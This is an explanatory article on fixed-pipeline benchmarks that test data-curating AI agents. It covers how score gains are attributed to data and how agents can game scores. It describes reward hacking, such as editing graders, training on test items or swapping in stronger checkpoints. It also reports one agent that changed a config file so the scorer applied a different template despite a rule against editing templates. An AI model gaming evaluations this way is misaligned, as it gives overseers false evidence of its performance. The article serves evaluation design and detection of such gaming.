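# Fixed training pipelines for testing data-curating AI agents, and how scores are gamed when agents can reach the evaluation

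## What the score is supposed to measure

A data-curation benchmark for AI agents tests how well an agent can improve a machine-learning model by changing only the data from which the model learns. The agent is a language model set up to run commands, write files and work over many steps towards a goal. The benchmark's organisers supply the code that prepares the data, trains the model and marks the model's answers. They run this code unchanged on every submission, an arrangement known as a fixed pipeline, so that they can attribute differences in score to differences in the data.

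The inference from score to data quality depends on conditions that are easy to break. An agent with write access to the marking code can raise its score without improving any model, and even an agent with no access to any code can add the test questions to the training set.

### From examples to a score

A language model consists mostly of weights, a very large collection of numbers that determine what text the model produces for a given input. During training, software runs an example through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and moves on to the next example. One full pass through the examples is called an epoch. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, which people later test or use.

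*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides model development into stages. Pre-training on enormous amounts of text takes weeks or months and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then refines the base model, in part by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specific set of examples. Benchmarks for data-curating agents mostly use fine-tuning because a run can finish in hours, so an agent can try many data sets.

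Fine-tuning data is typically a list of requests paired with good responses. Curating it means deciding which examples to keep, repair or drop, and how much of each kind to include. Preprocessing then converts the chosen examples into the format the training software accepts. It splits the text into tokens (the short fragments a language model processes), inserts markers between request and response, and truncates text that exceeds a length limit. These details can matter a good deal. If the limit cuts off the last line of most worked solutions, the model trains on the reasoning but on very few of the final answers.

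An ordinary benchmark is a set of test questions and a procedure for marking the answers. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reduces benchmarking to splitting the data in two, letting model builders do as they like with the training part, and ranking their models on the test part. For a language model, the evaluation software feeds each question to the checkpoint and collects the reply. A short piece of code called an answer parser then finds the final answer in the reply and compares it with the key. The score is usually the percentage of answers that match.

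An agent that curates data repeats this process over many rounds. It starts with a candidate pool, the examples it may use, and writes a data policy, usually a script, that turns the pool into a training set. It submits the result to the harness, the software outside its control that checks the submission, trains the model and computes the score. After seeing the score, the agent revises its policy and submits again. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of this kind, Curation-Bench, in which a standard session has ten rounds.

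### The score as a composition

The whole process fits in one line:

S = E(T(M₀, P(D)))

D is the training data and P is the preprocessing applied to it. T is the training procedure, which takes the starting model M₀ and the processed data and produces a checkpoint. E is the evaluation, which takes the checkpoint and produces the score S. E includes the test questions, the prompt wording, the model's generation settings, and the parser. Kang and colleagues write their score in nearly the same way, but without a separate term for preprocessing.

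Let F stand for everything except the data, so that S = F(D). Suppose an agent replaces D with a new set D′ and the score moves to S′. If F has stayed the same,

S′ − S = F(D′) − F(D)

and only the data can account for the difference, apart from chance. Chance does enter, since training software shuffles the examples and two runs on identical data rarely give identical scores. A gain has to be larger than that run-to-run spread before anyone should explain it.

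Now suppose the pipeline has changed too, from F to F′. The difference then has two parts:

S′ − S = [F′(D′) − F(D′)] + [F(D′) − F(D)]

The second bracket is the effect of the new data under the old pipeline, which the benchmark is meant to measure. The first is the effect of changing the pipeline. A leaderboard shows only their sum, so a gain of five points could come from a data effect of five, of zero, or of minus three offset by a pipeline effect of eight. To separate the two, somebody has to run the old pipeline on the new data. A harness with a fixed pipeline does this automatically for every submission, provided that M₀, P, T and E all stay the same. Replacing M₀ with a stronger starting model invalidates the comparison, just as editing the parser does.

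Holding F constant is not enough. The test questions are a sample that stands in for all questions of that kind. If the organisers drew them at random, and nothing about the draw influenced the training data, the percentage correct is an unbiased estimate of how the model would do on the rest. Once D′ depends on the particular questions in the test, the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased. The data has still caused the higher score, but the score no longer measures how well the data teaches the subject. This condition applies to the particular questions and not to their subject, so an agent can fairly include examples of long division in the training data for a test that contains long division, as long as they aren't the test's own problems.

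The Max Planck essay compares models to exam students and asks whether one would prefer a weaker student who prepared better or a stronger student who prepared less. Picking the stronger student requires adjusting for preparation, so the essay proposes fine-tuning every model on the same task-specific data before testing. In a data-curation benchmark, the student is always the same M₀, and the organisers want to compare the preparation. They therefore need a rule that distinguishes teaching the subject from handing over the exam paper.

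### One gain, four causes

The score by itself gives little information. In an invented example, a small model trains for one epoch on 10,000 arithmetic word problems with worked solutions. The test has 2,000 other problems, and the parser accepts a bare number after the word "Answer". The model gets 1,200 right, a score of 60%. After some change, the score rises to 65%, or 1,300 right. Four different changes could have caused the increase.

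The agent might have found mistakes in 2,000 of the worked solutions and replaced those solutions with correct ones. The model would then have learned arithmetic better from the corrected examples and answered a hundred more questions correctly.

Or the data might be unchanged, but the training configuration now runs for three epochs instead of one. The model has also improved at arithmetic here, but because of more computation, and the agent has discovered nothing about data.

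A more lenient parser could raise the score without any training, leaving the model's weights unchanged. On a hundred questions, the model gave the right number in a form the original parser rejected, such as "1,250" with a comma or "12 apples" with a noun. The new parser accepts those forms.

Finally, the agent might have put 250 of the test problems, with their answers, among the 10,000 training examples. The model would have solved 60% of those, or 150, anyway. If it memorises all 250, it gains the other 100 and the score rises to 65%, even though only one training example in forty is a test problem. The model is no better than before at problems it has not seen.

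It is impossible to choose among these from "60% to 65%" alone, but further runs can distinguish them. The table gives the expected score, ignoring random variation, when someone runs the submitted data through the original pipeline, first with the same test and then with 2,000 new problems of equal difficulty.

| Cause of the gain | What changed | Reported score | Original pipeline, same test | Original pipeline, new problems |
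|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected solutions | D | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Extra epochs | T | 65% | 60% | 60% |
| Lenient parser | E | 65% | 60% | 60% |
| Memorised test items | D | 65% | 65% | 60% |

Running the original pipeline removes the gains from the extra epochs and the parser. It doesn't remove the gain from the memorised items, because they are in D, the one thing the agent is allowed to change. Only new questions can expose that gain, so the benchmark needs another defence against it.

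In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) make the same point with two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning and the other with prior access to the answer key. They argue that a score depends jointly on at least five things: the system, the harness, the elicitation budget (roughly, how much effort the evaluator allows the system to spend), the population of questions sampled, and the state of contamination. They observe that common practice is to report only the model and the score.

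### Names for what goes wrong

Reward hacking is the broadest term. It means raising the measured score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to agents that carry out research from start to finish. It counts acts such as fabricating result files, editing the grader or training on the test data as hacks, but treats trying many ideas, or saving computation while still doing the real task, as legitimate. The paper concludes that an observer cannot identify a hack from the score alone and must examine the trajectory, the full record of the agent's commands, files, notes and results, because the difference lies in how the agent obtained its reward.

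Whether the extra epochs count as a hack depends on what the benchmark's score is meant to measure. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent choose its own training methods, so a longer run is ordinary work there. In a benchmark that asks for better data, the same edit earns the agent credit for better data that it did not produce, even though the resulting model is better. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, also define cheating by the purpose of the evaluation, as exploiting a gap between what a task "is intended to measure and its implementation". They write for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models.

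Evaluator tampering is narrower and means changing the code, settings or files that compute or report the score. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) adds the condition that the reported number no longer reflects true performance on the intended test. The two definitions differ when an agent repairs a real fault in the parser, such as rejecting a correct answer of "1,250" because of the comma. The new score may be more accurate, but it isn't comparable with scores from the old parser, so the repair is as damaging as fraud when the score is used to credit the data. The proper course is to fix the parser for everyone and rescore every submission.

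An agent can also exploit a scorer without modifying it. Hamin and Edelman use "grader gaming" for any solution that scores highly through a flaw in the scoring and misses the spirit of the task, whether or not the agent has edited anything. Angulo and colleagues sort cases by asking whether the act changes what information the system has about the answer or how the scorer treats an answer already given. The first kind belongs with leakage, while the second calls for a better scorer.

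Leakage is any path, even an indirect one, by which information about the test items reaches training. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that relies on machine learning, gives the example of normalising the training and test data together. Normalising rescales each measurement by its average and spread. If the researcher computes these over both sets at once, information about the test set enters the training set, even though no test record does. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes routes by where the information enters. Records from one person or device may be on both sides of the split, test examples may have near-duplicates among the training examples, or information may enter through the evaluator when someone repeatedly scores against the same test and keeps whatever raises the score.

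Contamination is leakage in which the test items, or close copies of them, are in the training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) also counts paraphrases, translations and discussions derived from the items, and lists ways this material can get into training data, from web pages that happen to reproduce a benchmark to developers who deliberately train on it. Angulo and colleagues use the word more broadly, to cover the documents the questions were written from and even a familiar pattern of question. This broader usage has some merit, but it makes contamination much harder to distinguish from honest teaching.

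### Gaming and honest error

Of these terms, only reward hacking, in its everyday sense, implies that someone meant to cheat. People leaked test data into training long before agents did, mostly by mistake. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) collected reviews from 17 scientific fields in which leakage and related errors affected 329 papers. Some of the errors are basic, such as having no separate test set, but others take knowledge of the field to spot. For example, one study predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether the patient took drugs for it.

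An agent can make all of these mistakes. One agent might download a public collection of mathematics problems without noticing that it includes the test questions. Another might open the test file, copy the questions and give the copy a harmless name. Both could submit the same D and receive the same S. The difference between them doesn't affect whether the data deserves credit for the score, and the organisers should throw out both scores. But it does affect what people should expect of each agent elsewhere. Any evidence of the difference is in the trajectory, including which files the agent opened, what it wrote in its notes, and whether it continued after finding the overlap.

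The evidence often does not settle whether a score was gamed. Atinafu and Cohen classify a case as inconclusive, not as a compromise, when the reported score disagrees with a trusted recomputation but no log shows an edit to the evaluator or a forbidden read of the test data. That seems the right default, since a mismatch can also come from noise. Identifying a real exploit also does not require a theory of the agent's motives. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that any finite evaluation omits some of what its designers care about, and that optimisation against it can neglect the omitted part even when no agent is malicious.

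### Why the question became practical

People have long worried about optimising a test score. The Max Planck essay cites Goodhart's law, which warns against putting competitive pressure on a statistical measure. It also says that statisticians wanted test sets locked in a vault, while machine-learning researchers put them on the internet for anyone to download. For decades, though, researchers did the optimising themselves, writing each experiment by hand and answering to colleagues.

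In 2025 and 2026, coding agents took over much of that loop. A general-purpose agent can now inspect a data set, write the script that filters it, launch the training job, read the logs, recover from a crash and try again, for hours, without anyone watching each step. It is usually told to raise one number. In many machine-learning tasks, as Atinafu and Cohen point out, the code that produces that number is in the agent's workspace, where the agent can read and edit it, so altering the scorer takes no more skill than altering the model. Any agent with internet access can also download public test sets. Designers of automated systems have begun to respond. *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (2026) describes runs in which the agent cannot alter the evaluation scripts and may not include benchmark questions, or transformations of them, in its training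 sources.

Li and colleagues observe that the automatic checks used to score research agents also serve as reward signals when developers train agents by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high reward. If nobody catches an undeserved gain, it misplaces a submission on a leaderboard, and the next agent also trains on it as an example of success.

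## How a benchmark lets the agent change only the data

### Contests for people

Fixed pipelines predate data-curating agents by several years. In 2021 Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, launched a competition in which the code was fixed and entrants worked on the data, a noisy collection of handwritten Roman numerals. Ng wrote in The Batch's *Ready, Set, Improve the Data!* that contests had for decades held the data set fixed while entrants worked on the code.

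*A Data-Centric Approach for Training Deep Neural Networks with Less Data* (Motamedi, Sakharnykh and Kaldewey, 2021) describes one of the winning entries in a competition. The organisers fixed a shortened version of ResNet50 (a standard image-recognition network) and its training settings, and kept a test set of 2,420 images hidden. Entrants could submit at most 10,000 images. The 2,880 images supplied at the start gave an accuracy of 64%. To clean these, the winners trained a helper network on 200 hand-checked images and ranked the rest by how badly it predicted their labels. A person then checked both ends of the ranking, and the team repeated the process until someone had certified every image. The cleaned set was about a third smaller and gave an accuracy of 69%. Adding new handwriting from volunteers and characters from computer fonts raised this to 83%, and 1,226 synthetic images added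 the last percentage point.

Fourteen of those twenty points came from having more examples, so without the cap on images, the contest would largely have measured who could collect the most handwriting. Entrants also divided their images into training and validation sets themselves, as the winning team Innotescus recounts in *How We Won the First Data-Centric AI Competition*. This gave them a small influence over training, because the training code used early stopping, which normally relies on the validation images to pick the final checkpoint.

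*DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco et al., 2023) applied the design at a much larger scale, to CLIP models. A CLIP model learns to match pictures with their captions, and can then classify images without further training. The candidate pool held up to 12.8 billion image-caption pairs from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In the main track, entrants submitted only a list of identifiers for the pairs to keep. The organisers' code trained a model from scratch on those pairs and tested it on 38 tasks. The organisers also kept three further test sets secret for the first year. The rules forbade any change to the training procedure, including the number of steps. Entrants could list a pair twice to give it more weight, and could use the names of test categories, for example by keeping pairs whose captions mention a triceratops. They could not examine a model's predictions on the test sets.

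To compare data sets on equal terms, Gadre and colleagues fix the size of the pool they are drawn from and the number of training samples the model sees. The sets themselves can differ in size, because deciding how much to throw away is part of curating. At the largest scale the model sees 12.8 billion samples, so it makes two passes through a set of 6.4 billion pairs and four through a set of 3.2 billion. Under this rule, a model trained on a filtered set of 1.4 billion pairs reached 79.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, compared with 72.3% for a model trained on the whole pool with the same computation.

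Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) extended the contest to text in *DataComp-LM*. They argue that researchers had compared training sets by using them on models with different architectures, settings and amounts of computation, which left it unclear whether one set was better than another. Their pool contains 240 trillion tokens. Entrants choose one of five scales, from 412 million to 6.9 billion model parameters (weights), and each scale fixes the model, the training settings and the number of training tokens. Entrants submit a filtered part of the pool or, in a second track, a mixture of the pool and outside sources. The organisers score the trained model on 53 tasks.

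With everything else held constant, changing details of the filter raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, from 35% to 44%. Extracting text from web pages with either of two newer tools, instead of using Common Crawl's own extraction, also raised scores on a core set of tasks by at least 2.5 points. Li, Fang and colleagues extracted the text once, when they built the pool, so every entrant starts from the same text.

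*DataComp-VLM* (Farina, Udandarao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same design to vision-language models, which take images and text and reply in text. Its corpus combines 160 data sets and totals 6 trillion tokens. Entrants may filter, mix, format and sample the corpus, while the organisers set the model size, between 1 and 8 billion parameters, and the training budget, between 6.25 and 200 billion tokens. The trained models are scored on up to 52 benchmarks. Farina and colleagues found that the mixture of sources mattered more than filtering, whereas Li, Fang and colleagues had found filtering by a trained model to be the key step for text.

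A smaller contest, *DCVLR*, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, comes closest to the agent benchmarks. Entrants picked or made 1,000 or 10,000 examples, starting from a pool of a million, to fine-tune one fixed vision-language model. All these contests, though, score only the finished data set, so an entrant who reached it by luck gets the same score as one who reached it by careful study.

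### One round of Curation-Bench

Curation-Bench keeps the fixed pipeline and adds the search for a good data set to what it records. Kang and colleagues define a task as a list of six things:

τ = (M₀, D_pool, B, T, E, C)

M₀, T and E are again the starting model, the training procedure and the evaluation. D_pool is the candidate pool, B the data budget, and C the constraints on a submission, such as its file format. A data policy π yields a training set D_π = π(D_pool) of at most B examples, and its score is

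S(π) = E(T(M₀, D_π)).

Here T also includes the preprocessing, so the same code puts every submission into the model's conversation format and trains only on the response in each example.

In the main task, M₀ is LLaVA-1.5-7B, a vision-language model with about 7 billion parameters, before it is fine-tuned on images with questions and answers. The pool is LLaVA-665K, a public collection of 665,298 fine-tuning examples from six sources. More than half come from COCO, a large set of everyday photographs. The others include questions about book covers, questions about text in pictures, and about 40,000 conversations without images. The budget is 10,000 examples.

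The agent works inside a container, a sealed-off software environment. The container holds a task description, the read-only pool, logs from earlier rounds and a starter script that picks examples at random. The agent also has commands to check, train on and evaluate a data set. It may rewrite the script and create new data sets, but the rules bar it from changing the training recipe, the evaluation code or the contamination checks.

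In each round, the agent inspects the pool and its earlier results, writes or revises the script, and runs it to produce a data set. When the agent submits the set, the harness checks that the file has the right columns and number of rows, and audits it for overlap with the test questions. If the set fails, the harness returns it to the agent before any training. Otherwise, the harness archives the set, freezes it for the rest of the round, and invalidates any training result the round already had, so that a score from an earlier version of the data can't be attached to a later version.

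Training always starts from M₀, so an agent can build on what it learned about the data in earlier rounds but not on an earlier model. The harness trains for one epoch on a single graphics processor, with a fixed learning rate, schedule and batch size, and keeps the part of the model that processes images frozen. With 16 examples per weight update, 10,000 examples make 625 updates.

The harness then runs the checkpoint on eight public benchmarks, which range from reading text in images to mathematical reasoning and resistance to visual illusions. A separate language model, also fixed, grades the answers that need judgement. The harness converts each result to a scale of roughly 0 to 100 and averages the eight. The evaluation code stops if the expected checkpoint is missing, and it archives old outputs before a rerun, so leftover files cannot be mistaken for new results. The agent receives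 the average and the eight separate scores.

For each round, the harness saves the script, the list of chosen examples, the audit result, the training output, the scores and the agent's notes under a commit hash, an identifier that version-control software computes from the saved files. Anyone can later look up which policy produced which score.

The benchmark's written rule requires exactly the target number of rows, but its formal definition allows fewer, and the logs show that several runs with 6,000 to 9,000 examples still received scores. In practice, the budget seems to have been a maximum. Because training lasts one epoch, an agent that submits 8,000 examples also shortens training to 500 updates. One such agent wondered in its notes whether the smaller set was acting as "regularization", or limiting overfitting. That effect would come from the training schedule as much as from the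 data.

### What 10,000 examples are worth

Kang and colleagues ran four agents on this task, giving each three sessions of ten rounds. Two were commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4. The other two used the open models Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B inside OpenHands, a program that lets a language model operate a terminal. The instructions described the task and the commands but included no advice on choosing data.

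Without any fine-tuning, the model scored 28.8. Fine-tuned on the whole pool it scored 37.1, so the full data are worth 8.3 points. Claude Code averaged 33.7, and its share of that gain is

(33.7 − 28.8) / (37.1 − 28.8) = 4.9 / 8.3 = 59%.

It reached this with 1.5% of the examples. The table compares the agents with random samples and three published selection methods (ICONS, ARDS and LESS).

| Training set | Examples | Average score | Share of full-data gain |
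|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 28.8 | 0% |
| Random draw (mean of 10) | 10,000 | 31.9 | 37% |
| ARDS | 10,000 | 33.2 | 53% |
| ICONS | 10,000 | 33.3 | 54% |
| LESS | 10,000 | 33.6 | 58% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 10,000 | 32.8 | 48% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10,000 | 33.2 | 53% |
| Codex | 10,000 | 33.3 | 54% |
| Claude Code | 10,000 | 33.7 | 59% |
| Claude Code, best run with extra guidance | 10,000 | 34.9 | 73% |
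| Random draw | 100,000 | 33.7 | 59% |
| ICONS | 100,000 | 34.5 | 69% |
| Whole pool | 665,298 | 37.1 | 100% |

The agents clearly beat the average random draw; scores across draws had a standard deviation of 0.3. It is doubtful that they beat the published methods. For ICONS and ARDS, Kang and colleagues drew 10,000 examples at random from the larger selections that the methods' inventors had released, and these may not be the 10,000 that either method would rank highest. LESS, which estimates how much each example would help on the target tasks, is a fairer comparison because Kang and colleagues implemented it afresh for these tasks. Its selection step uses about as much computation as ten rounds of an agent's session. It finished 0.1 points behind Claude Code, so the agent seems to have matched it.

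The team also ran Claude Code on the smallest version of DataComp, where it filtered image-caption pairs for training a CLIP model from scratch. Its best policy scored an average of 0.166 over the 38 tasks, compared with 0.147 for the best filter from the original contest and 0.134 for the unfiltered pool. The contest filter keeps the 30% of pairs whose image and caption agree most closely according to an existing CLIP model.

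That lead over the filter holds within the rerun, but 0.166 isn't comparable with scores on the old leaderboard, because many of the web links in the pool had died by 2026, leaving 8.77 million of the original 12.8 million pairs. Gadre and colleagues had reported 0.173 for the same filter on the full pool. The unfiltered pool scored about the same in both years (0.132 and 0.134), so a general loss of quality doesn't explain why the filter's score fell so far. The model repeats each pair more often when fewer are left after filtering, which may account for some of the drop. The rest is unexplained, so the size of the agent's lead is uncertain.

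### Why the budget and the random draw belong to the design

Fixing the code is not enough to isolate the quality of the data. The starter script in the workspace already picks 10,000 examples at random, and an agent that submitted its output unchanged would on average gain 3.1 points over the base model, or 37% of the full-data gain. Presumably almost any sample from the pool teaches the model to look at a picture and answer in the expected form. Claude Code achieved 59% of the full-data gain, so its own contribution is the remaining 22 percentage points, or 1.8 points of score. Since an agent's reported score is the best of its ten rounds, the closer comparison is arguably the best of the ten random draws, which scored 32.5. By that comparison, Claude Code contributed 1.2 points.

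The budget also prevents agents from raising their scores by submitting more data. Training on 100,000 random examples gave a score of 33.7, the same as training on the 10,000 that Claude Code chose, the best selection in the table's main group. Without the budget, an agent could have matched that score by copying ten times as many rows at random. The full-data score of 37.1 came from 66 times as much data and 66 times as much training, so it is better treated as a reference point than as the score perfect selection would achieve.

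DataComp also used random subsets as a control. Filtering by how closely image and caption agree worked best when it kept about 30% of the pool. To test whether this was simply because CLIP models benefit from repeating a smaller set, Gadre and colleagues trained on random subsets of several sizes with the same number of samples seen. Larger random subsets always did better, so the benefit of the filtered sets had to come from which pairs the filter kept.

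No unit of budget makes training equal in every respect. DataComp counts samples seen, DataComp-LM counts tokens, and the main Curation-Bench task counts rows. Because answers vary in length, a policy that favours long ones gets somewhat more text to train on from the same 10,000 rows. This had no clear benefit in the published logs. When Claude Code chose the longest responses within each source, its score fell slightly, from 33.06 to 32.88.

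The margin over random selection also depends on the data budget, the starting model and the data pool. With 20,000 examples, Claude Code led the random average by 0.8 points, and with 50,000, Codex led by 0.6. The lead was 0.4 points with each of two newer Qwen starting models and with another pool, Vision-Flan. Good selection seems to matter most when the data budget is small and the starting model has more room to improve, though these extra comparisons rest on few runs.

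### How the agents searched

The agents had little trouble running the loop. Across more than 500 rounds, fewer than ten crashed for reasons other than outside incidents, and Kang and colleagues call execution "effectively solved" on their project page. The agents were less successful at choosing what to try.

In one typical session, Claude Code began by balancing the six sources and dropping the conversations without images, which scored 33.06. It then tried preferring long answers. From the third round on, it mostly adjusted how many examples came from each source. Taking 2,000 from each of the five image sources scored 33.23, and taking 2,500 from COCO and 1,875 from each of the others scored 33.63. The best round, which used slightly more examples from two of the question sets, scored 33.74. A Codex session spent several rounds changing only the seed, the number that determines a random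 draw.

Kang and colleagues measured this by having a language model label every round. A round opened a "new policy family" if the agent moved to a different kind of strategy, such as from filtering by length to selecting by training loss. It was "grounded" if concrete evidence justified it, and "shallow" if it was a reactive local adjustment with a weak rationale. Without extra guidance, 27% of Claude Code's rounds opened a new family and 47% were shallow.

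The fixed pipeline makes this interpretation possible. If agents could also edit the training recipe, a session with few new ideas about data might only mean that the agent spent its time tuning learning rates. Here every round was an attempt to choose better data, and the log records each attempt's score on the same test. The late gains, from 33.63 to 33.70 to 33.74, are much smaller than the spread among random draws, so they are not evidence that the last mixture is better than the one before.

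Adjusting the mixture is a reasonable way to start, given what Farina and colleagues found about mixtures in vision-language training. Kang and colleagues call it rational in the short term, because once an agent has a workable policy, small edits preserve what it learned in earlier rounds, while implementing a wholly different method might waste a round. They criticize the agents for rarely leaving the first family of methods that worked, even when a better one was available.

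To demonstrate this, they changed only the agent's instructions and kept the data pool, budget and training pipeline the same. Claude Code ran with each of four sets of instructions, called scaffolds, for ten rounds per session. Two scaffolds offered optional advice, one as a list of possible strategies and the other as summaries of research papers to consult when useful. The other two were mandatory. "Self-research" required the agent to write down an observation, a hypothesis and concrete evidence before each change. "Adapt papers" required it to choose a published method each round, implement it in code for this pool, and try other categories of method before repeating one.

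| Instructions | Mean score | Best score | New family | Grounded | Shallow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 33.7 | 34.0 | 27% | 57% | 47% |
| List of strategies | 33.8 | 34.0 | 43% | 51% | 46% |
| Paper summaries | 33.6 | 33.7 | 38% | 70% | 37% |
| Self-research | 32.9 | 33.3 | 34% | 91% | 9% |
| Adapt papers | 34.0 | 34.9 | 67% | 100% | 0% |

Some of these percentages follow from the instructions. An agent that must cite and adapt a published method every round will look grounded, and one that must rotate between categories will open new families. The labels also came from Opus 4.7, the same model that drove the agent. The scores are better evidence because the scaffold could not set them. Self-research greatly raised the share of grounded rounds but lowered the score, so careful justification was evidently not enough to improve results.

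In the best session under "adapt papers", the first five adaptations, most of them methods for removing near-duplicates or increasing variety, all scored below the session's random draw of 32.19. In the sixth round the agent ran the untrained starting model over 50,000 examples, measured its loss on each (how poorly the model predicted the text), and kept the 10,000 with the highest loss. The idea is that a model has most to learn from what it predicts worst. The score rose to 33.71, but the results for open-ended conversation and for reading text in images got worse, and the agent suspected that some high-loss examples were corrupt. Three rounds later it computed the loss on the responses separately and discarded the 5% of examples where that loss was most extreme, which raised the score to 34.86.

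That last gain of 1.15 points is almost four times the standard deviation of the random draws, and the pipeline did not change, so the noise filter probably caused most of it. About a third of the session's total gain over its random draw came from one benchmark, MMBench, which rose from 50.1 to 57.1, while the score for reading text in images did not improve.

It is less clear whether the "adapt papers" instructions reliably help. The mean rose by only 0.3 points, and the sessions varied more than those without guidance. Codex's reported runs offer some support because they showed the same ordering, with 34.3 under "adapt papers", 33.5 with the task alone and 33.0 under self-research. Kang and colleagues add that the binding scaffolds combine several ingredients, including the papers, the structured notes and a list of banned shortcuts, so we can't tell from the comparison which one matters.

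Short sessions were also part of the problem, since the average score kept rising when sessions were extended from 10 rounds to 50. Without guidance, it rose gradually as local adjustments accumulated. Under "adapt papers", the best policy still appeared within the first ten rounds, and the extra rounds mainly helped weaker sessions catch up.

### When the data can come from outside the pool

Agents are easiest to compare when they can only select examples, because everything in the training set was already in the pool. Kang and colleagues also tried a version in which the agent rewrites examples with the help of a second, smaller model. After ten rounds, the average score was 32.8 with Gemma3-4B as the rewriter, 33.4 with Qwen3.5-2B and 34.1 with Qwen3.5-9B. Changing the rewriter thus shifted the score by up to 1.3 points, which is comparable to a good agent's entire advantage over random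 selection. The rewriter can add knowledge that the pool never contained, so a comparison of agents has to keep the rewriter fixed along with the training code.

In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the agent searches Hugging Face, a public platform for data sets and models, instead of selecting from a closed pool. It gathers training data for five subjects at once, with limits on the number of entries and tokens in each round. Wang and colleagues describe everything but the data as fixed, yet the agent also chooses the learning rate, the batch size and a few other settings within set ranges, and decides which earlier checkpoint to train next. A higher score can therefore come from better data, better settings or a better starting point.

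## Preprocessing and training: closed, open or partly open

Curation-Bench closes all of preprocessing and training to the agent. ParetoRSI-Gym opens a few training settings, and PostTrainBench opens nearly everything. How much this matters depends on what an agent could gain by editing each part of the code. Some of those gains would be cheating, and others would be sound engineering but not evidence of better data.

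### If the agent could edit preprocessing

An agent that could redraw the split between training and test items could raise its score without copying a single question. Suppose a model answers 60% of all questions of some kind correctly, and a test has 2,000 of them. The standard error of its score is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 2,000) ≈ 1.1 percentage points,

so some draws of the test are a point or two easier than others. An agent that drew 20 such tests from a very large pool and kept the easiest could expect a score of about 62% with the same model. It could gain more by putting two questions about the same passage on opposite sides of the split. The score would be invalid under any rules, and an agent that did this on purpose would be cheating.

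A text filter can repeat the normalisation error described in REFORMS. Suppose the filter keeps the training examples whose vocabulary is closest to that of the test, and takes its word counts from the test file. No test question enters the training set, but the choice of examples depends on the particular test questions, which is leakage even if the gain is small. Word counts from a separate practice set would serve the same purpose without leakage.

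With formatting, an agent can gain a lot without any dishonesty. A chat template is the standard wrapping that marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. A model that has not been trained on the template often replies in a form the answer parser cannot read. The four base models tested by Rank and colleagues averaged 7.5% with the chat template and no examples, but 18.1% with the same weights, no template and a few worked examples in the prompt. On GPQA, a multiple-choice science test on which guessing gives 25%, they averaged 8.5% with the template and no examples, presumably because many replies contained no readable answer.

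An agent with access to preprocessing could wrap its training examples in exactly the template used in the test. The resulting model would be more useful to anyone who uses that template, so the gain is legitimate, but it doesn't come from better data. Small settings can also affect the score. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that trained a model several times without correcting its end-of-text setting, so it did not stop properly at the end of a reply. Correcting that setting could raise the score more than a good deal of work on the examples.

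In one PostTrainBench run, Gemini 3 Pro trained SmolLM3-3B with a different chat template from the one the scoring script used for that model. The rules barred the agent from editing the templates, so it changed the architecture name in the trained model's configuration file. The script then treated the model as a Qwen model and applied another template. The agent reported this in its final message. It had trained the weights itself, and the template mismatch was a real problem, but the workaround still replaced a part of the evaluation that the organisers had meant to hold constant.

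Some formatting is part of the data. If the agent ends every worked solution with the answer on its own line, it has changed D, and any resulting score gain counts in full under a closed pipeline.

### If the agent could edit training

The simplest way for an agent to raise its score is to use more computation. When Rank and colleagues varied the time allowed, agents averaged 10–12% after one hour. Claude Opus 4.5 levelled off after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max was still improving at ten. Extra hours also give an agent more time to find data and fix bugs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of computation. PostTrainBench allows longer training, but the resulting gain does not come from better data.

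The same goes for hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training starts, such as the learning rate and batch size. Tuning them is legitimate, but it can give two agents with identical data different scores, and the better tuner will look like the better curator. In PostTrainBench the agents revised data, settings and formatting together, in some cases through ten versions of a training script, so the final score combines the effects of all three.

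An agent can raise its score the most, with the least effort, by starting from a stronger checkpoint. The companies that released the four base models also released instruction-tuned versions, which they had already post-trained themselves. These versions average 51.1% on PostTrainBench, 43.6 points above the base models, while the best agent added 15.7 points in ten hours of work. Swapping in an instruction-tuned version is cheating if the rules name the starting model, although it would be the sensible choice for a company that only wanted a good model.

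A teacher model, which writes the responses for the training set, can bring in outside knowledge, just as a rewriter can in Curation-Bench. An agent may use one if the organisers allow it, but using one without permission breaks the rules even when the resulting examples are excellent.

### Ten hours and any method

PostTrainBench, which appeared in March 2026, allows most of this. Rank and colleagues give the agent a base model, a target benchmark, one H100 graphics processor, internet access and ten hours, but no starter code or training data. The agent may use any method, but must not train on test items, edit the scoring script or the templates, or submit a model that isn't derived from the one provided. Four base models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters and seven benchmarks make 28 combinations. A second language model reads the code from each run. If it flags the run for using test data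 or a forbidden model, the run receives the base model's score.

The overall score is a weighted average. Each benchmark's weight is inversely proportional to the gap between the official models and the base models on it:

wᵢ ∝ 1 / (official scoreᵢ − base scoreᵢ)

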